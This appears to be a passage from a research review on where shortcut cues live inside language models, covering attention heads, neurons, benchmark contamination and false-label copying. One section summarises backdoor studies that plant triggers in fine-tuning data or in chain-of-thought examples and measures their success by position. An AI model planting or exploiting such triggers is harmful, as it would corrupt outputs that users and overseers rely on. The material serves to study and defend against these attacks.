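It is unclear whether film reviews meet these conditions. Words such as "dull", "boring" and "waste" tend to occur together, but they may not cause the label in the required sense, since a reviewer's opinion plausibly produces both the words and the rating. In the model that Matton and colleagues use, for example, the relevant content is an effect of the label. GPT-2 also classified only 70% of negative reviews correctly when they had their original names, so a reliable name could remove many errors during training. It would have helped less if the model had already learned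 to use the sentiment words well.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, find the opposite result in a simpler network, with two layers and no attention. Every input consists of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is $y = -x_1 x_2$, so neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is informative alone, while a third number $x_3$ equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the log-odds shift above.) They prove that if $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows, the network learns $x_3$ first and exponentially fast. Its growing reliance on $x_3$ then suppresses the real rule. Accuracy tends to 100% where $x_3$ matches the label and to 0% where it doesn't, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the real rule without $x_3$.

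These theorems are compatible because different features are easy to learn in their settings. In the first, strongly correlated causes give training a dominant direction to follow. In the second, the real rule requires combining two inputs, while the shortcut requires only one. An actor's name resembles $x_3$ in that a single token is enough, but $x_3$ is present in every example, while the names were in 0.3% of examples in their dataset. Neither theorem covers a cue this rare and reliable.

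When the correlation is less extreme, with $\lambda$ constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule without forgetting the shortcut. It splits into two subnetworks, one for the rule and one for the shortcut. If transformers did the same, a model could score well on most inputs and still contain a working shortcut.

Counterexamples in the training data can help a transformer abandon a shortcut, at least in small experiments. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained tiny transformers to say whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. In a fraction $r$ of the training examples, the largest integer alone gave the right answer. They counted a run as successful if, at any point, the model correctly answered every item in a test set where the largest integer always misleads. For models with two layers and two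 heads per layer, the success rate rose from 0% at $r = 0.5$ to 43% at 0.7 and 77% at 0.9. For models with one layer and one head, it fell from 33% to 7% and then to 0%.

Their proposed explanation is that a model soon correctly answers nearly all the examples that fit the shortcut, so these stop producing large updates. The counterexamples then dominate training, with 9 to 17 times as much gradient at $r = 0.9$. A model with enough capacity can use this signal to learn the sum, but a smaller one keeps using the shortcut. The evidence for this mechanism is correlational. Under stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 15 of the 21 models that had escaped the shortcut later went back to it.

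This process needs counterexamples, and the main experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues had none because the actor's name always appeared with the same label in training. GPT-2 therefore learned the route through the early MLPs and late heads without ever being penalised for relying on the name. If the name had appeared with that label only 80% of the time, GPT-2 might have learned a weaker version of that route or a different one.

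The study also covers only one type of cue, in one dataset and one small model. A name suits the two-stage route particularly well because it occupies a token or two, which gives the early MLPs a definite place to add their signal. They would have no such place if the cue were that the whole review is written in capitals. A larger model also has many more heads that could do the copying.

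## Do the same components respond when the cue is in another position?

The most detailed evidence on this question comes from Laya, the model on which Khan and colleagues used attention knockout. Laya is an encoder with 421 million parameters that reads a text, a question and a list of options in one pass. Each option consists of a marker, a short name and a one-sentence description, in that order. The person writing the options states the rule in the description, so Laya should follow the description when it disagrees with the name, but it follows the name more than half the time.

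Khan and colleagues created such disagreements by rearranging the names and leaving everything else in place. They did this in three ways:

- In the swap test, every name moves to the next option, and the last name moves to the first option.
- In the pair test, the first two options exchange names. Only questions whose correct option is one of these two count.
- In the derangement test, the names move at random, but no name stays where it was and the result is never a plain shift. This requires at least four options.

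For example, in some questions, the model chooses which department should handle a message: billing, technical or other. After a swap, the name "billing" comes before the description of the technical department. If the message is about an invoice, a model that relies on the names now chooses the technical department.

The correct name therefore appears in a different place in each test. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Laya, and the table shows how often it chose that name in each test, before and after they blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name.

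| Test | No blocking | Blocked in layers 14–17 | Blocked in all 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap (951 questions) | 58.8% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Pair (466 questions) | 46.8% | 12.2% | 9.9% |
| Derangement (385 questions) | 67.8% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

Accuracy with the original names stayed between 86% and 87% throughout. Most of the other experiments, including the knockout that cut name-following from 67% to 16%, used a sample of 320 questions. Half of this sample came from two question types, hardware failures and sentiment, that were not used to select components. On that half, name-following fell from 75% to 19%. The model had seen all four question types in fine-tuning, but the result was similar for a second model that never trained on those two. Its name-following fell from 64% to 18% on the whole sample. The best window was the same or two layers later in all five versions of Laya, including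 two trained with randomised names.

Khan and colleagues also cut the markers off from the question, the text or the other options, four layers at a time, but this changed name-following by at most 6 points. Cutting the markers off from the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised it to 91% on the held-out types. Apparently, the markers receive information from both the name and the description in these layers, and the stronger signal determines the answer. With the original names, both signals point to the same option, so the model can still answer correctly when one is blocked.

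These results are hard to reconcile with a shortcut tied to an absolute position. The lists have between three and twelve options, and after each rearrangement a different marker reads the correct name. Each marker still reads the name of its own option, so the relation between marker and name stays the same.

The name always comes directly after its marker, so the distance between them stays the same. Laya is built on ModernBERT, which uses rotary position encoding, so its heads can pick out tokens by their distance. They may have learned to attend to a name, or just to the next few tokens. Putting the description before the name, or adding filler words between the marker and the name, would help distinguish these explanations.

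### Which heads read the name?

The knockout doesn't show whether the same heads respond to the name at the first option and at the fifth. To study individual heads, Khan and colleagues replaced the output of each of the 448 heads with its average and measured how much this reduced the name's effect. No single head accounts for the shortcut. The largest single-head effect was 8.8 percentage points, which is within the noise for 80 questions, and the ten strongest heads produced 29% of the summed effect.

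They ranked the heads on the swap test, then removed the top-ranked ones in all three tests, using the held-out question types. Each random row is an average over five draws.

| Heads removed | Swap | Pair | Derangement | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 74.3% | 42.5% | 90.3% |
| Top 10 | 66.9% | 68.9% | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| Random 10 | 73.6% | 75.7% | 40.0% | 90.2% |
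| Top 40 | 40.6% | 27.0% | 26.2% | 74.7% |
| Random 40 | 70.0% | 74.3% | 43.8% | 89.0% |

Heads chosen on the swap test also matter when the names move in other ways. With the top 40 removed, the model follows the name in 27% of the pair questions, compared with 74% when 40 random heads are removed. This comes close to a transfer test between positions, but Khan and colleagues didn't rank heads on the pair or derangement tests, so it is unknown how much removing the top 40 heads for those tests would reduce name-following. Removing the top 40 swap-test heads also lowers normal accuracy by 16 points. Some of the fall in name-following is therefore probably general damage, since a model that chooses at random also follows the name less often.

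Attention weights poorly predicted which heads the shortcut depends on. At a marker, head 16.1 puts 75% of its attention on the option's name, more than any other head, but it isn't among the twenty heads whose removal weakens the shortcut most. Head 15.4 is second on that list but puts almost no attention on the name. Across all heads, the correlation between attention to the name and causal effect was 0.01.

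Khan and colleagues wrote down predictions before running the experiments, and 9 of the 12 they could score failed. They expected the markers to read the names early, so that blocking layers 0 to 7 would cut name-following by at least 15 points, but it fell by at most 0.6 points. They also expected ten heads to produce at least half of the effect. They based these predictions on the input's layout and on what researchers know about similar encoders, so such knowledge is a weak basis for guessing where another model reads its cues. The questions were all synthetic and short, averaging about 100 input tokens, and the layers could differ for longer texts.

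### Training with the cue in one place and testing it in another

In a film review, the distance between an actor's name and the final token depends on where the name appears. Laya's tests keep the distance between the cue and the final token fixed, but researchers can vary it by inserting a cue at different positions in ordinary text.

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, planted cues while fine-tuning models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains small matrices to add to them. They inserted a token, such as a date, a country or an HTML tag, into training texts of only one class, a method they call seamless spurious token injection (SSTI). In one experiment, they inserted a single date at a random place in each of 25,000 test reviews. A model without the planted shortcut assigned 10,997 of the reviews to class 1,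 while a model that had learned to associate dates with class 0 assigned only 314.

*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026) compares three placements of the cue by measuring how much accuracy rises when the test reviews contain it and it points to the correct class. For a model with 335 million parameters and the smallest LoRA matrices, one planted token raised accuracy by 4.1 points at the beginning of the review, 4.2 at the end and 4.2 at random places. When the planted tokens amounted to 10% of the review's length, the gains were 11.6, 11.5 and 11.7 points. So the model learns the shortcut about equally well wherever the cue is placed.

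However, the token was always in the same kind of position in the test reviews as in the training reviews. These figures can't show whether a model trained with the token at the beginning would also follow it at the end. The experiment with random positions is more informative, because a model that responded to the date only in some positions couldn't have put almost 99% of the reviews in one class. But its training reviews also had dates in many positions.

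In a theoretical argument about LoRA, Mateos Salles assumes that a planted token shifts the model's representation $\phi(x)$ of a text $x$ by a fixed vector,

$$\phi(x_{\text{with token}}) = \phi(x) + \alpha\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is a direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. If the same $\psi$ applied wherever the token stood, a single direction would carry the cue from every position. This is an assumption of the argument, and the experiments don't test it. The internal evidence is limited to the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when a head concentrates on few tokens. In one head of the smallest model, it was about 6.9 for a review with planted dates and 7.6 for one without. That suggests the head looks at the dates, but the Laya results show that a head can look at a cue without contributing much to the shortcut.

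Research on backdoors, in which an attacker plants a cue called a trigger, includes tests that change the trigger's position. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with a trigger in 5% of the training examples. The success rate is the share of test sentences with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. When the trigger always came after the tenth word in training, the success rate was 85% in that position, 83% in random positions, 96% at the start and 97% at the end. Three other sets of results showed the same pattern at lower rates, with 34% to 41% in the trained position and 57% to 74% at the start or end.

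The cue was thus more effective in positions where it had never appeared in training. The paper mentions one possible reason: a cue in the middle of a sentence does not fit the words around it. Training with the cue in random positions gave lower success rates and weaker transfer. Mateos Salles found no such disadvantage from random placement, but in those experiments half of the examples in the chosen class contained the cue, so the model had many more chances to see it in each position.

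A change of position has a larger effect in *BadChain* (2024), where the attacker puts the trigger into worked examples in the prompt and doesn't train the model. On three sets of maths problems, the attack succeeded less often when the trigger was in a different place in the new question than in the examples. The model has only a few examples from which to infer the cue, so it may treat the position as part of it.

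These experiments measure only behaviour. There seems to be no experiment that trains a model on a cue in one position, tests it with the cue in another, and identifies the responsible components in both. The SST2 experiment could be extended to do this by ranking the heads with the trigger after the tenth word, then resetting the top-ranked heads when the trigger is at the end. If this removed the trigger's effect, the two positions would share heads. Otherwise, the model would be able to use other components when the trigger is at the end, even though it wasn't trained with the trigger there.

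### Writing at one position and reading at another

A cue's signal has to leave the cue's position to affect the answer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces this in Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pre-training. Nine tokens of Latin make the model switch from English to French. In the first 10% to 20% of the layers, many attention heads read the trigger tokens and combine them at the last position. The rest of the circuit runs through that position. If the model handles the trigger the same way when it appears elsewhere, only the early heads need to account for its position, and the later components can stay the same.

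Khan and colleagues used activation patching to follow the signal from layer to layer in Laya. They ran the model with the names swapped and restored the original activations at either the name tokens or the markers. The table gives the share of the correct option's lead that each patch recovered on the two question types used for selection.

| Restored positions | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
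|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Up to layer 15, correcting the names almost completely corrects the decision. By layer 20 this hardly helps, because the markers already carry information about the wrong names. A researcher who patched only one position could therefore conclude that the shortcut acts in early or late layers, depending on the position.

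Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied a similar process in 22 language models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The cue is the model's own earlier answer. For example, a model says whether chess is a sport and then whether chess is physically demanding, and its first answer influences its second. (The first answer can be relevant to the second question, so this isn't a pure shortcut.) Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the first answer, which makes the two conversations differ in exactly one token, and measured the coupling

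$$\kappa = \ell(q_2 \mid \text{Yes}) - \ell(q_2 \mid \text{No}),$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds of answering yes to the second question, $q_2$. Subtracting the residual stream at the answer token in the "No" conversation from that in the "Yes" conversation gives a direction for each first question. Averaging these over many questions gives one shared direction $g$.

Armstrong then fixed the activations' projection onto $g$ at its average value at every position in a band of layers. On conversations about new subjects, this left 6% of the coupling on average across the 19 instruction-tuned models, and at most 15% in any of them. Doing the same with a random direction left about 100% on average.

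The proposed mechanism has three steps:

1. The model writes its first answer along $g$ at the answer token.
2. Attention heads at later positions read it from there.
3. This shifts the second answer towards yes or no.

Patching supports the order of these steps. In early layers, inserting the "Yes" activation at the answer token of the "No" conversation reproduces the whole coupling. The effect shrinks in later layers because information from the original "No" has already reached the other positions. The decline begins 35% to 65% of the way through the Qwen models and 15% to 30% of the way through the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models.

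It is less certain that the later positions also hold the signal along $g$. The band starts at a layer where at least 90% of the coupling still depends on the answer token. Removing $g$ at that token alone throughout the band might keep the signal from reaching the later positions, so removing $g$ everywhere else might add little. Removing $g$ only at the later positions would test this. Armstrong removed it only at the answer token, but in a single layer, which left 16% to 88% of the coupling. The experiments also don't vary how far back the first answer is, so they show how a signal travels between positions but not what happens when the cue moves.

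Models differ much more in the heads that read the signal than in how much the signal depends on one direction. The ten highest-ranked heads carried all of the coupling in the three smallest instruction-tuned models but only 28% to 40% in those with 70 to 73 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a new system prompt also changed how the heads read the signal. When the prompt described a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of question pairs in which the first answer pulled the second the same way rose from 12% to 81%. With the assistant prompt, the ten heads chosen under the survey prompt pushed against the coupling. So even when the signal stays the same, heads found in one context may not have the same effect in another.

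The direction $g$ also has functions besides carrying the earlier answer. Removing it at every position raised Gemma-2-27B's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, to 15 times its normal value. When Armstrong edited every token except the first, perplexity rose only 10%, and the coupling was still gone. Many models direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, and editing that token can disrupt this. Even with the first token unedited, Qwen3-4B kept only 66% of its yes-or-no answers to questions asked on their own, although 16 of the 19 models kept at least 90%. This suggests that in some models $g$ partly encodes a general tendency to say yes or no.

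### Circuits that treat positions separately

If a component does different things at different positions, a single score for the whole text can be misleading. Positive and negative scores can cancel out when summed, as Haklay and colleagues found in GPT-2. Summing can also rank a connection too high, which they call overestimation. A connection that scores 10 at each of 15 positions totals 150 and outranks one that scores 100 at a single position, although the second may be the one that carries a cue. Ranking connections by their highest score instead of their total changed 17.5% of the top 1%, while using different samples of the data changed only 3.6%.

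Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores each connection separately at each position. For a head, this includes the connections between positions: the query vector at the attending token, and the key and value vectors at the token it attends to. If $z$ is the head's output and $z^*$ is its output after replacing one of these vectors with its value from another input, the method estimates the effect on the logit difference $M$ as

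$$\Delta M \approx (z^* - z)^\top \nabla_z M.$$

The gradient $\nabla_z M$ measures how $M$ responds to small changes in $z$, so the method doesn't need to rerun the whole model for every connection.

Position 7 can be a cue in one text and an article in another, so comparing texts position by position makes little sense. Haklay and colleagues instead divide each text into spans by role. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "war" is the subject, and "Black Plague" has the same role in another sentence even though it is longer. They add up a connection's scores within each span and average the totals over the examples.

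One of their tasks tests a shortcut based on gender stereotypes about professions. In "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", "she" refers to the doctor, but a model may choose the nurse. They selected examples in which this bias led Llama-3-8B to the wrong answer and searched for the circuit responsible. Circuits that could include a connection in one span and omit it in another reproduced the model's answers with far fewer connections than circuits that had to include it everywhere. Many connections therefore seem to matter for this bias only at particular places in the sentence.

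This doesn't show whether those connections would still matter if the cue moved. The method also requires the spans to come in the same order in every example, so it can't pool examples in which the cue moves past other parts of the text. Researchers would have to find a separate circuit for each order and then test whether altering the components of one circuit removes the shortcut when the spans are in another order.

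## Do the same components carry the shortcut in another dataset?

Two datasets can differ in topic, wording, label words and prompt format, and these differences affect different parts of the route from the cue to the answer. A new topic or new wording changes the text before the cue, which changes the vector at the cue. A new prompt format changes the distance between the cue and the final position. New label words change which outputs of a late head affect the answer. For example, an output that favours "positive" over "negative" may not affect a choice between "A" and "B".

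Similar errors in two datasets can have separate causes. For example, a model that overreacts to "no" in both sentence pairs and film reviews may use different attention heads for each.

### Sentence patterns as a cue

One natural shortcut appears in several datasets, although nobody has located its mechanism. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies models that associate a sequence of parts of speech with a subject area. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence but no meaning.

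To plant the correlation, they first fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples about places, people, organisations and creative works, giving each domain its own sentence patterns. The wording was neutral and indicated only that two things were associated. The instruction-tuned models completed 92% to 94% of the facts with the domain's usual pattern, but only 40% to 51% with a pattern from another domain. Replacing key words with their antonyms had little effect on accuracy when the usual pattern was kept (90% to 93%), but random words reduced it to between 13% and 24%.

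Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same problem in models they hadn't fine-tuned, using prompts for two existing datasets. When they replaced words with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on a sentiment task if the patterns came from the right domain and 48% if they didn't. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, it scored 61% and 46%. GPT-4o showed similar drops, from 69% to 36% on the sentiment task and from 44% to 21% on the other, while Llama-4-Maverick showed almost none. Of these models, only OLMo is known to have trained on the two datasets.

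The size of these drops is hard to interpret because Shaib and colleagues count a pattern as "in-domain" for an item if the model answers correctly with the original wording. A prompt that works with the original wording will probably also work with a synonym, so some gap would appear even in a model that ignores syntax. The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the patterns themselves.

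These results measure only behaviour, so we can't tell from them whether a few heads recognise familiar patterns in general or the model learned each pattern separately. The fine-tuned models would suit a transfer test, in which researchers could choose heads using facts about places that have the wrong pattern, then reset the same heads on facts about creative works.

### Neurons that carry leaked answers

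In a study of benchmark contamination, neurons passed something close to a test of transfer between datasets. A model is contaminated if its training data included the questions it is later tested on. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) suspected that such a model recognises the question or its format and takes a shortcut to the answer instead of working it out. This is a looser sense of "shortcut", because the model is supposed to read the question anyway.

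They created contaminated models by fine-tuning Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B on half of the test questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. They also fine-tuned clean models on other data. To find the neurons responsible, they used two scores. The first compares the activation $a$ of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ between a contaminated and a clean model, at the last token $x_T$ of each prompt in a dataset $D$:

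$$S_i^l = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \bigl(a_i^l(x_T \mid \text{contaminated}) - a_i^l(x_T \mid \text{clean})\bigr)^2}.$$

A large difference shows only that the two models use the neuron differently. The second score is causal. Zhu and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with those of the base model, the version before any fine-tuning, and measured the change in accuracy:

$$C = \bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{cont}} - \text{acc}_{\text{cont, patched}}\bigr) + 1 - \bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{\text{clean, patched}}\bigr).$$

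For example, if the patch lowers the contaminated model's performance by 10 points and the clean model's by 1 point, $C$ is $0.10 + 1 - 0.01 = 1.09$. A high $C$ therefore requires a patch that causes a large drop in the contaminated model and little or no drop in the clean one. To save time, $C$ was computed for blocks of 512 adjacent neurons, so it can't distinguish the neurons within a block.

Because a maths answer is many tokens long, the researchers repeated the patch before each new token. Each time, they ran the base model on the text so far and copied the chosen activations into the model under test. Patching the 5,000 top-ranked neurons lowered the contaminated model's accuracy to roughly that of the clean model, whose accuracy hardly changed. Patching 20,000 neurons made both models worse. The 5,000 neurons are 1.4% of those in Llama2-7B and 1.1% of those in Mistral-7B.

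Zhu and colleagues then used the neurons they had found on GSM8K to patch models contaminated with two other maths benchmarks, MAWPS and MATH. The table shows results for the Llama2-7B models trained five times on the leaked questions. The last column shows what share of their advantage over the base model the patch removed.

| Leaked benchmark | Base model | Contaminated | Contaminated, patched | Advantage removed |
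|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18.5% | 80.0% | 30.2% | 81% |
| MAWPS | 29.1% | 83.2% | 38.5% | 83% |
| MATH | 8.5% | 29.6% | 12.8% | 80% |

The neurons that Zhu and colleagues found on one benchmark work equally well on the other benchmarks. Part of the remaining advantage may be real skill. On a separate set of maths problems, the model that had seen the GSM8K questions five times scored 23.7%, compared with 16.7% for the base model.

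The clean models are evidence that copying activations from the base model doesn't simply undo everything learned in fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on SVAMP, a different set of word problems, scored 37.8% on MAWPS, almost 9 points above the base model, and kept 37.0% after the patch. The result for the model fine-tuned on GSM8K's training questions is less clear. After the patch, its score on the test questions fell from 35.0% to 28.5%, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a shortcut based on the benchmark's format. It could also have lost some real skill, although its score on MAWPS rose from 39.9% to 45.2%.

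The three benchmarks are similar, so this is evidence of sharing among maths problems, not across tasks in general. Zhu and colleagues located a new set of neurons for the science questions in ARC-Challenge and didn't test the old set there. They also didn't compare the transferred neurons with neurons located on MAWPS or MATH, so it is unknown whether those would remove more of the advantage. They found that the neurons differ greatly between architectures.

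### Heads that copy false labels

In an earlier experiment, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023, *Overthinking the Truth*) tested far fewer components on a wider range of datasets. They gave language models examples with false labels, followed by a new item to classify. The false labels were consistent within a prompt, so every vegetable might be labeled "sport" and every sport "animal". With 40 such examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, scored 28 points lower on average than with 40 correctly labeled ones.

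To see where the errors arise, they calculated the answer the model would give if it stopped after each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples. After a certain layer, it kept rising with correct examples but fell with false ones, an effect they call overthinking. In GPT-J, this split appeared between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. But the effect can depend on the prompt format. On one set of film reviews, accuracy rose and then fell with only 10 of 15 formats.

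Removing the late attention heads had almost the same effect as removing the late layers entirely, so Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that copy the false labels. They called them false induction heads, after induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. If $\text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from the new item $x$ to the label $y_i$ of example $i$, and there are $K$ possible labels, its score is

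$$PM^h = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{same class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{other classes}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i).$$

With three labels, a head that puts 0.5 of its attention on the labels of same-class examples and 0.2 on the other labels scores $0.5 - 0.2/2 = 0.4$.

Halawi and colleagues computed this score only on a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals. They took the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and set their outputs to zero on 14 other datasets, including film reviews, news topics and pairs of medical questions. This reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by 38.9% on average, while zeroing five random heads made little difference. Accuracy with correct examples fell by only 1.3 points, so the model doesn't seem to need these heads just to produce an answer.

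They didn't choose heads separately on each dataset, but another of their experiments gives a rough idea of what is achievable. Zeroing every attention head after layer 16 raised average accuracy with false labels from 37.4% to 47.6% and lowered it with correct labels from 65.5% to 64.5%, which closes 40% of the gap. The five heads from the toy dataset therefore do about as much as all the late heads together. (The comparison is approximate because 38.9% is an average of percentages over the datasets.)

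Transfer was less reliable when only half of the labels were false. Removing the same five heads then closed 15% of the gap on average. It closed 66% of the gap on a set of poems but widened it by 20% on SICK, a set of sentence pairs. The average gap in this setting was only 12 points, so small changes in accuracy produce large percentages.

These heads don't carry a shortcut in the strict sense, because copying the labels of similar examples is usually a sensible way to follow a prompt. It fails here only because the labels are false. Removing such heads can therefore reduce accuracy. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that Llama-3-8B lost substantial accuracy when 1% of its heads, chosen for their induction behaviour, were removed. Without examples, the model scored at about chance on those tasks, so it had to rely on the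 examples.

Five heads also may not be enough in every model. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated 63.7% of the benefit of earlier context in one model but only 3.6% in GPT-2-large.

Later studies support other parts of the result in newer models. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, found overthinking in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on eight classification tasks. They stopped the models early instead of removing heads. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, put one false example among correct ones in prompts for Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, which lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points. In one task, 81% of Qwen3-4B's new errors followed the false example's rule. They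 identified heads in the early and middle layers that attend too much to certain positions, and late heads that then reduce their support for the correct rule. Masking a few of these heads improved performance by over 10%.

### One set of heads on five tasks

The closest later experiment to the one on GPT-J studied a different kind of copying. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma-2-9B sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5. With 16 examples, the model gave the shifted answer to a new sum 86% of the time. Using path patching, they identified six heads that carry the extra 1. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those the same heads produced on a prompt with ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

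They then used the same six heads on four other tasks: sums with answers two too high, multiple-choice questions in which the correct letter moves by one, a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, and addition in base 8. The patch greatly reduced the number of shifted answers in all four, but some remained in the multiple-choice and cipher tasks, so other components must contribute there. The test is fairly demanding because the topic, format and answer tokens all change at once. Heads in Laya also kept some of their effect on question types that Khan and colleagues hadn't used to select them, but those questions had the same format as the ones used for selection.

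Base-8 addition is the most relevant of the four because the model solves it with a shortcut. In base 8, 25+16 is 43, whereas the ordinary base-10 answer is 41. From the examples, Gemma seems to learn that it should sometimes adjust the ordinary sum, but not when to do so. It adjusted 7% of the sums that needed no change. It made the right change in only 16% of the sums where both digits had to change and 14% of those where only the last digit did. With the six heads patched, it made no adjustments, whether unnecessary or correct.

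### Different neurons with a common signal

Two datasets may share a signal even if researchers find different neurons in each. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, looked for neurons that predict whether a model's answer is false. They sampled ten answers to each question from Gemma 3 4B and kept only the questions for which all ten were right or all ten were wrong. They then trained a classifier on all 348,160 neurons, with a penalty that reduces most weights to zero. The neurons with nonzero weights are the "hallucination neurons".

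They did this separately for general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions from web searches (NQ-Open), which gave sets of 10, 8 and 4 neurons. They also tested each classifier on the other datasets without retraining it. The table reports the AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 0.5.

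| Datasets | Shared neurons | AUROC, first to second | AUROC, second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA and BioASQ | 4 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| TriviaQA and NQ-Open | 1 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| BioASQ and NQ-Open | 0 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The sets for BioASQ and NQ-Open have no neuron in common, yet the classifier from NQ-Open reaches 0.81 on BioASQ.

Both results can hold because many neurons have nearly the same activations. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation $x$. Together they contribute $(w_1 + w_2)\,x$ to the classifier's prediction, so the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights. The penalty, $|w_1| + |w_2|$, is also the same for any split of a positive sum into nonnegative weights, so small chance differences in the data determine which neuron keeps its weight. (A penalty on squared weights would instead favour an equal split.) The weight may fall on the first neuron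 in one dataset and the second in another, even though both neurons carry the signal in both datasets.

Gemma's neurons fit this explanation. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier left out. The selection was also unstable within a single dataset. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and repeated the procedure, the average Jaccard overlap was between 0.45 and 0.69. The overlap between TriviaQA and BioASQ was 0.29, which is less far below the overlap within a single dataset than it is below a perfect 1. A short list of neurons from a classifier like this is therefore weak evidence that two datasets have separate mechanisms.

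The transfer also has limits. When the BioASQ classifier labelled answers from the other two datasets as true or false, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false answers) was 50%, the same as guessing. It still ranked the answers better than chance, so its cut-off between true and false was probably wrong for the new data.

More importantly, the neurons have only a small causal effect, and it is the opposite of what one would expect if they caused false answers. Setting nine TriviaQA neurons to zero lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2%, while doing the same to random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. If the nine neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy. The study therefore shows that classifiers can read a common signal, but not that this signal produces the errors. It also examines false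 answers in general, which can have many causes, rather than the effect of a planted cue.

### Do tasks with similar heads behave alike?

Experiments on input length can vary both the heads and the behaviour under controlled conditions. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, with six layers of six heads, on two tasks at once, one with short inputs and the other with long ones, such as additions of up to 16 digits and subtractions of up to 32. Models trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits. Some that also trained on subtraction could add longer numbers, depending on their random starting weights. Training on long inputs was not enough by itself, since addition did not improve beyond 16 digits when the second task was to copy the first of two long numbers.

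Cai and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and recorded the loss of accuracy, which gave a map of 36 numbers for each task. Across successive points in training, when the maps for addition and subtraction were more similar, the model's accuracy on the two tasks was also more similar across input lengths. For tasks on strings of letters, similarity in accuracy was also correlated with the similarity of the head maps, but not with the similarity of the attention patterns. For addition and copying, it was correlated with neither.

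This is a correlation, and part of it could come from the measurement. If a model already fails at long additions, removing a head can hardly make it worse, so a map based on long inputs would look different from the subtraction map for that reason alone. A causal test would remove the heads that matter for long subtractions and check whether the model loses the ability to do long additions but not short ones.

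The same design could test whether shared heads spread a shortcut. A model could train on film reviews with planted names and restaurant reviews without them. If shared heads spread the shortcut, the model should also rely on the names when they appear in restaurant reviews, and rely on them more at points in training when the two head maps are more similar. Resetting the heads chosen on the film reviews should then remove the errors the names cause on restaurant reviews.

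## Do different misleading cues use the same attention heads?

A user's opinion, an irrelevant fact and a wrongly labelled example can each lead a language model to the same wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues tested whether they do so through the same attention heads. They used the suggested answer, the irrelevant fact and the fake earlier answer, and added a fourth cue, the wrong example, which shows the same question earlier in the prompt with the wrong option marked as the answer.

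They added these cues to questions from four datasets: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text), LogiQA (logic puzzles) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Models followed the cue on 4% to 98% of the questions they answered correctly without it, depending on the model and the type of cue.

### Eight heads for four cues

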